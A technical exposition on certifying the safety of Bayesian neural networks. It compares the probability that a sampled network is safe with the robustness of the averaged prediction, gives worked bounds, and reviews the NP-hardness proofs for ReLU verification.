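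The derivation requires only that each weight vector either pass or fail, so it also covers rules without a fixed output set. Cardelli and colleagues define two measures. In the first, a network fails if its softmax output at any point in $T$ differs by more than $\delta$ from its output at the central input $x^*$. The permitted outputs then depend on $w$, but the passing weights still form a set with a probability.

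The second measure tests whether the predicted class changes, where the class is drawn at random from the softmax probabilities. The weight vector $w$ alone no longer determines whether the network passes, so the indicator must be replaced by the probability, given $w$, that the drawn classes agree. A network that gives two classes equal probability throughout $T$ passes under the first measure but is likely to fail under the second.

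### When the weight distribution is a list

If the weight distribution consists of vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(N)}$ with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$, the integral becomes a sum:

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\, \mathbf{1}_H\big(w^{(i)}\big).$$

If there are three possible networks with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is unsafe, the probability of safety is 0.7. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, each of the $N$ sampled weight vectors has probability $1/N$. A vector that appears three times in the sample counts three times, because the chain records its current vector again whenever it rejects a move.

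Monte Carlo dropout, which Cardelli and colleagues also test, gives a finite distribution too, because it multiplies the trained weights by random zeros and ones. If $n$ independent switches each turn one hidden unit on or off, there are $2^n$ possible networks with known probabilities, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the total probability of the safe ones. With 128 switches, that sum has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ terms.

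### The two-weight network

For the network $f_w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x))$ with outputs limited to 1, the integral is simple enough to evaluate. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be independent standard Gaussians, and start with the single input $T = \{1\}$. The network fails when both weights are positive and their product exceeds 1. If $w_1$ has the positive value $t$, then $w_2$ must exceed $1/t$, which has probability $1 - \Phi(1/t)$. Averaging over $t$ with the standard Gaussian density $\varphi$ gives

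$$\Pr(w \notin H) = \int_0^\infty \varphi(t)\,\big[1 - \Phi(1/t)\big]\, dt \approx 0.0522,$$

by numerical integration, so $P_{\text{safe}} \approx 0.948$.

Now let $T = [-1, 1]$. The network also fails when $w_1$ is negative, $w_2$ is positive and $|w_1| w_2 > 1$. This region mirrors the first, has the same probability and does not overlap with it. The probability of failure therefore doubles to about 0.1045, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ falls to about 0.896.

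No single input in the interval is that likely to cause a failure. A positive input $x$ causes a failure only if $w_1 w_2 > 1/x$, which becomes less likely as $x$ shrinks, and negative inputs behave symmetrically. The table compares four questions about the same network and weight distribution.

| Input | Probability that the output is permitted |
|---|---|
| drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$ | 0.981 |
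| fixed at $x = 0.5$ | 0.985 |
| fixed at $x = 1$ or at $x = -1$ | 0.948 |
| every input in $[-1, 1]$ at once | 0.896 |

The failure probability in the last row is more than five times that in the first. Only the last row gives $P_{\text{safe}}$ for the interval.

### Pointwise safety and safety on the whole set

The inequality between the last two rows holds in general. Since $H$ is contained in $H_x$, the set of weights that behave acceptably on $x$, it cannot have the larger probability. This is true for every $x$ in $T$, so

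$$P_{\text{safe}} \le \inf_{x \in T}\, \Pr_{w \sim q}\big(f_w(x) \in S\big).$$

The right-hand side is the lowest pointwise probability, the infimum being the greatest lower bound when no input attains a minimum. The size of the gap follows from the same containment. For each $x$, the difference between the two probabilities is the probability of the weights in $H_x$ but not in $H$, so the gap is

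$$\inf_{x \in T}\, \Pr_{w \sim q}\big(f_w(x) \in S, \ \text{but } f_w(x') \notin S \ \text{for some other } x' \in T\big).$$

The gap is zero if almost every unsafe network fails at the same input. In the one-weight network $\max(0, wx)$ on $T = [0.8, 1.2]$, every unsafe network fails at $x = 1.2$, so the pointwise probability at that input and $P_{\text{safe}}$ are both 0.977. In the two-weight network, only the unsafe networks with positive $w_1$ fail at $x = 1$, and only those with negative $w_1$ fail at $x = -1$. Each input leaves out half of the unsafe networks, so the inequality is strict and the gap is about 0.052.

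The two sides correspond to attackers with different knowledge. An attacker who must choose an input before the weights are drawn can make the two-weight network fail about 5.2% of the time, and randomising between 1 and $-1$ does not help. An attacker who sees the weights first can match the sign of $w_1$ and succeeds 10.4% of the time. The second attacker is realistic if a manufacturer draws one network and ships it, because the attacker can study that network before choosing an input. If the system draws new weights for every query, the attacker may have to choose the input first, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ then understates safety.

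The lowest probability of safety at any single input can exceed $P_{\text{safe}}$ by almost 1. Three ReLU units can produce a triangular spike of height 2, centred at a point $b$ and 0.02 wide at its base. Let $T = [0, 1]$, require the output to be at most 1, and draw $b$ uniformly from $T$, shifting the three biases together. A fixed input breaks the requirement only if it lies within 0.005 of $b$, so every input is safe with probability at least 0.99. But every drawn network exceeds 1 at the peak of its spike, so $P_{\text{safe}} = 0$. Adding a little independent noise to each weight would give this distribution a density without changing these probabilities much. So when $T$ is infinite, testing one input at a time does not by itself give a useful lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

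### A bound through the expected output

Wicker and colleagues (2020) give a second inequality for the rule that output $i$ must exceed a positive number $a$. With $S = \{y : y_i > a\}$,

$$a\, P_{\text{safe}} \le \inf_{x \in T}\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[f_{w,i}(x)\big].$$

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed $a$ when its average is small. The paper does not state that the output must be non-negative, and the result can fail otherwise. One counterexample is $f_w(x) = wx$ with a standard Gaussian weight, $T = \{1\}$ and $a = 0.5$. The probability of safety is $\Pr(w > 0.5) \approx 0.31$, so the left-hand side is about 0.15, which exceeds the expected output of zero.

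Raw scores can usually be negative, because the last layer has no activation. The inequality does hold for softmax probabilities, and there it is most informative in reverse. If $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.9 for the rule that class $i$ has a probability above 0.6, the class probability averaged over $q$ is at least 0.54 at every input in $T$. For outputs that can be negative but never fall below $-B$, applying Markov's inequality to the output plus $B$ gives the corrected bound

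$$P_{\text{safe}} \le \frac{\inf_{x \in T} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[f_{w,i}(x)] + B}{a + B}.$$

The appendix proof also contains slips. Its first line subtracts from 1 the probability that some input gives an output in $S$, where it should say outside $S$, and the error carries through the next few lines. With the complement restored, the argument reads

$$\begin{aligned}
P_{\text{safe}} &= 1 - \Pr_{w \sim q}\big(f_w(x) \notin S \ \text{for some } x \in T\big) \\
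&= 1 - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Big[\sup_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}[f_w(x) \notin S]\Big] \\
&\le 1 - \sup_{x \in T}\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\mathbf{1}[f_w(x) \notin S]\big] \\
&= \inf_{x \in T}\, \Pr_{w \sim q}\big(f_w(x) \in S\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality holds because the average of a maximum is at least as large as the average of any one of its terms. For $S = \{y : y_i > a\}$ and non-negative $f_{w,i}$, Markov's inequality then completes the proof:

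$$\inf_{x \in T}\, \Pr_{w \sim q}\big(f_{w,i}(x) > a\big) \le \frac{1}{a}\, \inf_{x \in T}\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[f_{w,i}(x)\big].$$

The printed proof omits the index $i$ from the probability and the factor $1/a$ from the last expression, although the proposition includes both. Without the factor, the bound can fail when $a$ is below 1. For example, a network that always outputs 0.6 exceeds the threshold $a = 0.5$ with probability 1, which is greater than its expected output of 0.6.

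Even when it applies, the bound can be loose. In the two-weight network at $x = 1$, the output exceeds 1 with probability 0.052. The output's expected value is the product of two half-Gaussian averages, $1/(2\pi) \approx 0.159$, so the bound is about three times the true probability.

### Why Gaussian weights never give certainty

A Gaussian density with a positive variance for every weight is positive at every weight vector. If some nonempty open set contains only unsafe weights, it contains a closed box of positive volume on which the density is at least some $c > 0$. The unsafe weights then have probability at least $c$ times the volume of the box, so $P_{\text{safe}} < 1$.

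If $S$ is closed and the activation function is continuous, a single unsafe weight vector makes $P_{\text{safe}} < 1$ under a Gaussian $q$. This is because $H$ is closed, so every unsafe vector has a neighbourhood of unsafe vectors, to which $q$ assigns positive probability. If the output layer has biases, setting them to a forbidden output and all other weights to zero gives an unsafe vector. Such a network therefore has $P_{\text{safe}} = 1$ only if the specification permits every output. By a similar argument, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is positive if at least one weight vector satisfies the specification with some margin.

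With a Gaussian prior and a softmax likelihood, the exact posterior is also positive everywhere, so approximation is not the cause. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) conclude that these networks are usually "unsafe by default", so they reject weight samples outside a verified set. By contrast, a finite list of networks can have a probability of safety of exactly 1.

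The size of the gap between $P_{\text{safe}}$ and 1 matters more than its existence. In the one-weight example, the failure probability is 0.023 when the standard deviation is 0.1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 puts the limit 20 standard deviations from the mean and lowers the failure probability to about $3 \times 10^{-89}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic would round the resulting $P_{\text{safe}}$ to 1.

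### Whose probability it is

If a system draws its weights from $q$ while it runs, as the controllers of Lechner and colleagues do, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the chance that a draw is safe, whether or not $q$ resembles the true posterior. An analyst who reads $P_{\text{safe}}$ as a degree of belief, given the data, needs the posterior itself, which $q$ only approximates. Wicker and colleagues (2023) write $p(w \mid D)$ for whichever approximation they have computed, so their guarantees concern $q$ even where the formulas appear to concern the posterior.

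The substitute can make $P_{\text{safe}}$ too high or too low. If the posterior gives each weight a standard Gaussian distribution but makes the two weights always equal, the two-weight network at $x = 1$ fails whenever $w_1 > 1$, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.841. If the weights are instead always equal in size and opposite in sign, the network never fails and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 1. An approximation that uses the correct distribution for each weight but treats the weights as independent would give 0.948 in both cases.

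A general limit on the error comes from the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. $H$ is one such set. Writing $P^q_{\text{safe}}$ and $P^{\text{post}}_{\text{safe}}$ for the values under $q$ and the true posterior,

$$\big|P^{q}_{\text{safe}} - P^{\text{post}}_{\text{safe}}\big| \;\le\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(q,\, p(\cdot \mid D)\big) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid D)\big)}.$$

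The second step applies Pinsker's inequality. A divergence of 0.02 limits the error to 0.1, so a computed value of 0.99 guarantees a probability of at least 0.89 under the posterior. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that the inequality gives no information once the divergence reaches 2, since no two probabilities differ by more than 1. It lists the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $d_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, as the better choice in that range. At a divergence of 2, this bound still allows an error of 0.93.

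When the probability of safety is close to 1, a noticeably tighter bound than Pinsker's is available. Sorting the weights into safe and unsafe cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the two resulting yes-or-no distributions is also at most 0.02. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that bounds on such distributions are always at least as tight as Pinsker's version, although they have to be inverted numerically. For a probability of 0.99 and a divergence of 0.02, this raises the guaranteed probability from 0.89 to about 0.956.

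In practice the divergence is rarely known, because it contains the intractable $p(D)$, and it can be large for reasons that don't affect the probability of safety. In the regression network with 128 hidden units, a Gaussian fit covers essentially one of the $4 \times 10^{215}$ copies of each weight vector, which alone makes the divergence about 496. But $H$ contains either all the copies of a vector or none, so if $q$ matched the posterior around its one copy, both would still give the same probability of safety. The computed value can therefore be accurate even when the divergence is too large for the general bound to guarantee it.

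*Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) proposes a workflow that uses quantities computed during fitting to bound the approximation error. The workflow bounds the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. This limits the error in averages such as posterior means, but does not by itself limit the error in $P_{\text{safe}}$, because moving a weight vector a tiny distance can take it across the boundary of $H$.

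Existing measurements concern predictions. Izmailov and colleagues compared the class probabilities from an independent-Gaussian fit with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The total variation distance, averaged over test images, was 0.136 on CIFAR-10 and 0.245 on corrupted images. Comparing one Monte Carlo chain with the other two gave 0.074 and 0.133 on the same image sets, so part of the difference comes from imperfect sampling. Averaging predictions over weights cannot increase the distance, so, sampling error aside, the weight distributions must be at least as far apart as the predictions. The error in $P_{\text{safe}}$ could be smaller or larger than these figures. Monte Carlo is also an imperfect reference, since Izmailov and colleagues point out that a chain can miss regions holding most of the posterior probability.

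Other evidence is more favourable to simple approximations. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) finds that the error from ignoring correlations is large in shallow networks and falls rapidly with depth. However, the models were small, and the comparison was with a Gaussian that includes correlations, so the result leaves out the error from using a Gaussian at all. The tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a simple Gaussian gives the wrong uncertainty in a problem built to expose that weakness, but adds that such approximations can still give good estimates in practice. Both papers concern uncertainty in general, and neither tests whether the approximation assigns the right probability to $H$.

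If a system draws weights from $q$ for each use and receives an input in $T$, the probability of a forbidden output is at most $1 - P_{\text{safe}}$, however the input is chosen. Even with the right distribution, this bound is not an accident rate, because forbidden outputs may be much less frequent, as the uniform inputs in the table illustrate, and a forbidden output need not cause an accident.

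The risk also depends on how often a system draws its weights and whether vehicles share a draw. Lechner and colleagues consider a 99.9% safety guarantee insufficient for autonomous vehicles deployed by the million. If each of a million vehicles carries its own draw and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.999, about 1,000 of them carry an unsafe network on average. If they all share one draw, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them carry the same unsafe network. A vehicle that independently redraws its weights at each of 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance of using safe networks throughout.

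## How it differs from the robustness of the averaged prediction

The probability of safety concerns a single network drawn from $q$. Most users of Bayesian neural networks instead average the outputs of many such networks and act on the average, so an attacker has to change the average to change what the system does.

### Decision robustness

Write $p_{w,i}(x)$ for the softmax probability that the network with weights $w$ gives class $i$, and $\bar p_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[p_{w,i}(x)]$ for its average over the weight distribution. The usual decisions are

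$$\hat y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[f_w(x)\big] \ \text{ in regression}, \qquad \hat y(x) = \arg\max_i\, \bar p_i(x) \ \text{ in classification}.$$

In Bayesian decision theory, the mean output minimises the expected squared error, and the class with the highest average probability minimises the chance of a wrong label, provided the model's probabilities are right.

In classification, a Bayesian neural network averages after the softmax, which can change the predicted class. Suppose that two networks give the scores $(2, 0)$ and a third gives $(0, 9)$. The average scores, about $(1.33, 3)$, favour the second class, but the average softmax probabilities, about $(0.59, 0.41)$, favour the first. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) verifies the average of the softmax rather than of the scores, because Bayesian networks make their predictions that way.

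Wicker and colleagues define a Bayesian network as decision robust for $(T, S)$ if $\hat y(x) \in S$ for every $x \in T$. For the rule that class $c$ wins, this means

$$\min_{x \in T}\, \min_{j \ne c}\, \big(\bar p_c(x) - \bar p_j(x)\big) \ge 0.$$

The probability of safety is the probability that a weight vector drawn from $q$ gives a network that meets the specification for every $x$, so the worst input can differ from one weight vector to another. Decision robustness requires the prediction averaged over $q$ to meet the specification for every $x$, so an attacker needs a single input that causes wrong outputs under enough of the weight vectors to make the averaged prediction fail. Decision robustness either holds or doesn't, because averaging over $q$ leaves nothing random.

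### Neither property implies the other

Suppose a problem has two classes and three equally likely networks. Each network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 everywhere in $T$, except near one input, where the probability dips to 0.1. Every network fails somewhere, so $P_{\text{safe}} = 0$. If the dips don't overlap, at most one network is wrong at any input, so the average never falls below $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.63$ and the averaged prediction is right throughout $T$. With 100 such networks, the average would stay above 0.89, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ would still be 0.

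Now suppose that 70% of the weights always give the right class a probability of 0.6, while the other 30% all give it 0.1 at the same input. Then $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.7$, but the average at that input is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$, so the averaged prediction is wrong. Even with $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.99$, the averaged prediction can still be wrong if the safe networks are barely confident. If they give the right class 0.504 and the remaining 1% give it 0, the average is about 0.499.

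The second example also shows that averaging and voting can give different answers. At the shared input, 70% of the networks still rank the right class first, so a majority vote would be correct. Berrada and colleagues write the averaged requirement as $\Pr_{w \sim q}(f_w(x) \in S) \ge p_{\min}$ at every input, which sets a minimum share of votes. Their classification experiments instead verify the average softmax probability, and a Bayesian neural network can pass one test and fail the other.

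Regression allows larger discrepancies because the outputs have no fixed limits. Suppose the specification requires outputs to lie in $S = [-5, 5]$. If 999 networks in 1,000 output 0 and the other one outputs 10,000, the mean is 10, which is outside $S$, although $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.999$. If half the networks output 6 and half output $-6$, the mean is 0, which is in $S$, although $P_{\text{safe}} = 0$.

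When $P_{\text{safe}} = 1$ and $S$ is convex, the mean output is also in $S$, because any average of points in a convex set lies in that set. This can fail when $S$ is not convex, as with the rule "never advise descent". Suppose $q$ is split equally between two networks that satisfy the rule but whose average rewards favour descent. Then $P_{\text{safe}} = 1$, but the averaged system advises descent.

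### When a high probability of safety protects the average

A link does exist if the safe networks are confident. Suppose that every network in $H$ gives class $c$ a probability of at least $a$ on all of $T$. Probabilities are never negative, so leaving out the unsafe networks can only lower the average:

$$\bar p_c(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[p_{w,c}(x)\, \mathbf{1}_H(w)\big] \;\ge\; a\, P_{\text{safe}} \qquad \text{for every } x \in T.$$

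If $a P_{\text{safe}}$ exceeds one half, the rival classes together have probability less than one half, so the averaged prediction is $c$ everywhere in $T$. For $a = 0.9$, a probability of safety above 0.556 is enough. For $a = 0.6$, it must exceed 0.833, so the 0.7 in the example above is too low.

An analyst can include $a$ in the specification by permitting only outputs with $p_{w,c} \ge a$. Raising $a$ can lower $P_{\text{safe}}$, so it makes sense to try several values of $a$ and keep the largest product $a \, P_{\text{safe}}$. Any certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ can replace it in the formula.

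With many classes, the winning class may have an average probability well below one half, so a condition on its lead works better. If $c$ is at least $\kappa$ more probable than every other class under each safe network, its average lead is at least $\kappa P_{\text{safe}} - (1 - P_{\text{safe}})$, because $c$ can trail another class by at most 1 under an unsafe network. This bound is positive when $P_{\text{safe}} > 1/(1 + \kappa)$. For example, if $c$ has probability 0.4 under every safe network and no other class exceeds 0.1, then $\kappa = 0.3$, and a probability of safety above 0.77 guarantees that $c$ has the highest average probability.

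Conversely, a confident average limits the share of networks that fail at any one input. A network that does not rank $c$ first gives it a probability of at most one half, so an average of 0.9 at $x$ means that at least 80% of the networks rank $c$ first at $x$. But different networks can fail at different inputs, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ can still be zero.

### Which property to certify

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) objects that the probability of safety is "not directly related to adversarial attacks on the BNN decision". Berrada and colleagues had made a similar point two years earlier, calling the averaged setting less restrictive and more practical. The counterexamples support the objection for any system that acts on the average, because they show that an attack on the decision can be absent when $P_{\text{safe}}$ is low and present when it is high.

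Wicker and colleagues in effect answer this by treating $P_{\text{safe}}$ and decision robustness as separate properties and bounding both. In their account, $P_{\text{safe}}$ measures compliance, while decision robustness concerns the decision a user would take. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since Patanè and Laurenti co-wrote both 2023 papers.

The collision-avoidance study by Wicker and colleagues shows why $P_{\text{safe}}$ must be distinguished from the robustness of the averaged prediction. They bounded $P_{\text{safe}}$ for each of their 1.8 million input boxes. It was certainly above 0.98 in 74% of the boxes and certainly below 0.05 in about 21%, and roughly 6% were undecided. Comparing this with the system's 92% accuracy, they conclude that about 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. But the accuracy of a Bayesian network normally refers to its averaged prediction,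 whereas $P_{\text{safe}} < 0.05$ means that nearly every individual network errs somewhere in the box. The averaged advisory could still be right throughout such a box. Their bounds on the averaged prediction don't show how often this happens, because they computed those bounds on larger boxes with gaps in between.

### Bounds from a partition of the weights

The average $\bar p_c(x)$ is an integral over all weights, and it has no usable formula for a network of any size. Wicker and colleagues bound it by choosing disjoint weight boxes $J_1, \dots, J_n$ and finding limits on the class probability within each. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of $J_i$ under $q$, then for every $x \in T$,

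$$\sum_{i} \pi_i \min_{\substack{x' \in T \\ w \in J_i}} p_{w,c}(x') \;\le\; \bar p_c(x) \;\le\; \sum_{i} \pi_i \max_{\substack{x' \in T \\ w \in J_i}} p_{w,c}(x') + \Big(1 - \sum_i \pi_i\Big).$$

Weights outside all the boxes count as 0 in the lower bound and as 1 in the upper bound. Bound propagation supplies the limits within each box. These limits may be looser than the true minimum and maximum, but the inequality still holds.

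Suppose that one box has probability 0.6 and class probabilities between 0.7 and 0.95, a second has probability 0.3 and class probabilities between 0.4 and 0.8, and the rest of weight space has probability 0.1. The lower bound is $0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54$ and the upper bound is $0.57 + 0.24 + 0.1 = 0.91$. With two classes, 0.54 is enough to certify the decision. The second box adds 0.12 to this lower bound, but it could not count toward a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ because some of its networks may fail.

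On a traffic-sign network with two classes and 471,000 parameters, Wicker and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 0.81 on the averaged prediction for a photograph of a speed-limit sign. The bound holds for every image whose pixels each differ from the photograph by at most 2/255, so no attack of that size can change the averaged decision. For a nonsense sign, the upper bounds for both classes were below 0.75 across the whole input set, which certifies that the network remains uncertain.

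In the collision-avoidance study, the gap between the two bounds averaged 0.08 for the Gaussian weight distribution and 0.11 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where it reached 0.72 on the worst inputs.

The method has a limitation that comes from the order of operations. Each box gets its own worst input, so the lower bound can never exceed the middle term in

$$\sum_{i} \pi_i \min_{\substack{x \in T \\ w \in J_i}} p_{w,c}(x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Big[\min_{x \in T} p_{w,c}(x)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{x \in T} \bar p_c(x).$$

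In the example with three networks, the middle term is 0.1 and the right-hand side is 0.63. A box bound over all of $T$ would therefore fail to show that the average is safe. The analyst can fix this by splitting $T$ into pieces small enough that no piece contains the dips of two networks, but splitting quickly becomes impractical when the inputs are images.

For regression, Wicker and colleagues replace the softmax with the raw output. Under Gaussian weights, the output outside the boxes is unbounded, so the formula as written gives no finite bound on the mean without a separate argument about how fast the tails of $q$ decay.

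### Bounds computed layer by layer

Berrada and colleagues avoid partitioning the weights. For a correct class $c$ and a rival $j$, they look for an upper bound on the largest average violation, $\max_{x \in T} (\bar p_j(x) - \bar p_c(x))$. If the bound is at most zero for every rival, the decision is robust. (Their printed condition has the two classes the other way round, which appears to be a slip.)

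The calculation treats the distribution of activations at each layer as an unknown, and a constraint links it to the distribution at the next layer. Lagrangian duality, a standard optimisation tool, replaces constraints with penalties for breaking them. A penalty ordinarily uses one number per constraint, but here each constraint concerns a whole distribution, so the penalty uses a function $\lambda_k$ of the activations at layer $k$. Any choice of these functions gives a valid upper bound if the final evaluation is exact or errs upwards, though a poor choice makes the bound loose. The experiments on Bayesian networks use linear functions, and an optimiser adjusts their coefficients.

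They tested this on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 units and allowing each pixel to change by 0.025. The share of test images with a certified decision rose from 60.2% with plain bound propagation to 74.6%. The increase took about 520 extra seconds of computation, compared with 16 seconds for bound propagation alone.

The method requires weights with bounded ranges, so Berrada and colleagues truncate each Gaussian at three standard deviations. Adams and colleagues criticise this step because a single weight stays within that range 99.7% of the time, but all the weights do so at once much less often. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, they give the probability that every weight is in range as 0.1%. For the digit network, which has about 407,000 weights, it is about $10^{-478}$. The certificate is valid for a system that uses the truncated weights,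 but it does not formally cover the average under the original Gaussian.

Adams and colleagues handle Gaussian weights without truncation. They define $V_k(z)$ as the average final output of a network whose activations at layer $k$ are $z$, and compute it backwards from the last layer:

$$\begin{aligned}
V_K(z) &= \mathbb{E}\big[h(W^{(K)} z + b^{(K)})\big], \\
V_{k-1}(z) &= \mathbb{E}\big[V_k\big(\sigma(W^{(k-1)} z + b^{(k-1)})\big)\big].
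\end{aligned}$$

Here $h$ is the softmax in classification and leaves the output unchanged in regression. If the weights of different layers are independent under $q$, then $V_0(x)$ is exactly the averaged prediction at $x$. Each step averages over the weights of only one layer. Solving a problem backwards in stages like this is called dynamic programming.

The two-weight network $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x))$ with standard Gaussian weights is small enough to solve by hand. Taking the outer ReLU as $h$, the last step gives $V_1(z) = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, w_2 z)] = z/\sqrt{2\pi}$ for $z \ge 0$. The step before it gives

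$$V_0(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_1(\max(0, w_1 x))\big] = \frac{|x|}{2\pi}.$$

On $T = [-1, 1]$ the mean output never exceeds 0.159, far below the limit of 1. The averaged prediction is therefore robust, even though about one draw in ten is unsafe.

In larger networks the functions $V_k$ have no simple formula, so Adams and colleagues bound each one above and below with piecewise linear functions and propagate these bounds backwards through the network. Berrada's method is closely related mathematically, because the penalty functions that would make its bound exact satisfy the same backward recursion.

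Adams and colleagues measure the largest change per pixel for which they can certify the decision. In their introduction, they claim an average improvement of 93% over Berrada's method on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, at about a thousandth of the computing time. In their printed results for that dataset, the certified changes are only about 78% larger on average, and the method is only about 35 times faster, with a mean running time of 22 seconds against 768. On convolutional networks, Berrada's method certified larger changes, in some cases by more than 70%. Adams and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking share of the weight distribution that the truncated method covers as networks grow.

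### Matching the measure to the deployment

$P_{\text{safe}}$ is the relevant quantity for a product that ships with one network drawn from $q$. Researchers still use measures of this kind. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes an evaluation that attacks each of 100 sampled networks separately and combines the outcomes. The attack takes a single gradient step, so it can miss adversarial inputs and make the networks look more robust than they are.

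If the system acts on the average, decision robustness is the property to certify. Real systems average over a finite number of draws, though, so a certificate for the exact average does not automatically apply to them. With 100 fresh draws per query and an exact average of at least 0.81, the chance that the sampled average falls below one half is at most $5 \times 10^{-9}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. This holds for an input chosen before the draws. If the system reuses the same 100 networks, an attacker can study them, and the analyst should treat those networks as the weight distribution. Adams and colleagues note that in this case their recursion bounds a weighted sum of ordinary networks.

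Both properties describe behaviour on one input set. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) instead examines the loss under attack on data not used for training, in models without hidden layers. In its experiments on the Abalone dataset, training the posterior for robustness lowered the loss under attack from 1.254 to 1.218 but raised the ordinary loss from 1.159 to 1.173.

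In some applications, the averaged prediction is the wrong output to use. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car at a junction that will either turn in front of an oncoming vehicle or wait. The average of the two predicted paths matches neither. The paper's method adds random noise to the input many times, clusters the resulting predictions, and averages within each cluster after trimming outliers. It then outputs one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to the size of its cluster.

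The guarantee follows from a known property of Gaussian noise. If the noisy predictions at $x$ fall in a region with probability at least $p$, then the noisy predictions at any input within Euclidean distance $r$ of $x$ fall there with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For $p = 0.99$ and $r = \tau/2$, this bound is 0.966. Figueiredo and colleagues combine such bounds into a lower bound on the probability that the final output lies in a union of regions, one per cluster. A union need not be convex, so it can include both turning and waiting but exclude the paths in between. The bound applies to each nearby input separately, so it is a pointwise guarantee, not a bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. In their simulated quadrotor experiments, the method had 90% fewer collisions than the best earlier form of smoothing.

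## Why the exact probability is intractable

The earlier examples have one or two weights, so a formula or a one-dimensional integral was enough to find $P_{\text{safe}}$. Larger networks raise four difficulties. Deciding whether a single weight vector is safe can be hard, and deciding whether every vector in a weight box is safe can be harder still. Even when both tests are easy, adding up the probability of the safe weights can be hard. The exact posterior also has no usable formula to integrate.

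### Testing a single weight vector

For a ReLU network with a fixed weight vector $w$, a box $T$ and linear constraints, deciding whether the network violates the specification somewhere in $T$ is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, because a violating input is such a proof. Completeness means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

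The 2017 proof of the result by Guy Katz and colleagues had a gap in each half. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) describes and repairs both. The first gap concerns the length of a proof that a violating input exists. Such an input is a list of real numbers, and Katz and colleagues gave no limit on how many digits those numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange guess which hidden units are active instead of guessing the input. For a given pattern of active units, the network is linear in $x$, so the search for a violating input becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with a moderate number of digits, which supplies the missing limit.

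The second gap concerns the proof that the problem is hard. That proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Network inputs can take values between 0 and 1, so the translation has to rule those out. Katz and colleagues tried to do so with the function

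$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \epsilon - 1),$$

which they believed to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$ only when $x$ is close to 0 or 1. But at $x = 1/2$ both terms are zero for any $\epsilon$ below one half, and in fact every $x$ in $[0, 1]$ passes the test. Sälzer and Lange use $|x - 1/2| - 1/2$ instead, which two ReLU units can compute and which is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. They also prove that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

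A more recent translation is short enough to check by hand. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives each variable an input $x_i$ in $[0, 1]$ and writes $\ell$ for $x_i$ where the variable appears plainly and for $1 - x_i$ where it appears negated. Each clause adds to the output

$$\frac{2}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\ell_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3}{3} - \frac{1}{3}\right).$$

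If $k$ of the three values are 1 and the others are 0, the first part equals $k/3$, and the second subtracts $(k-1)/3$ when $k$ is at least 1. A true clause therefore adds $1/3$ and a false one adds nothing. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. If there are $m$ clauses and $u$ is the smallest number of them that any assignment leaves false, the largest output over $[0,1]^n$ is therefore $(m - u)/3$.

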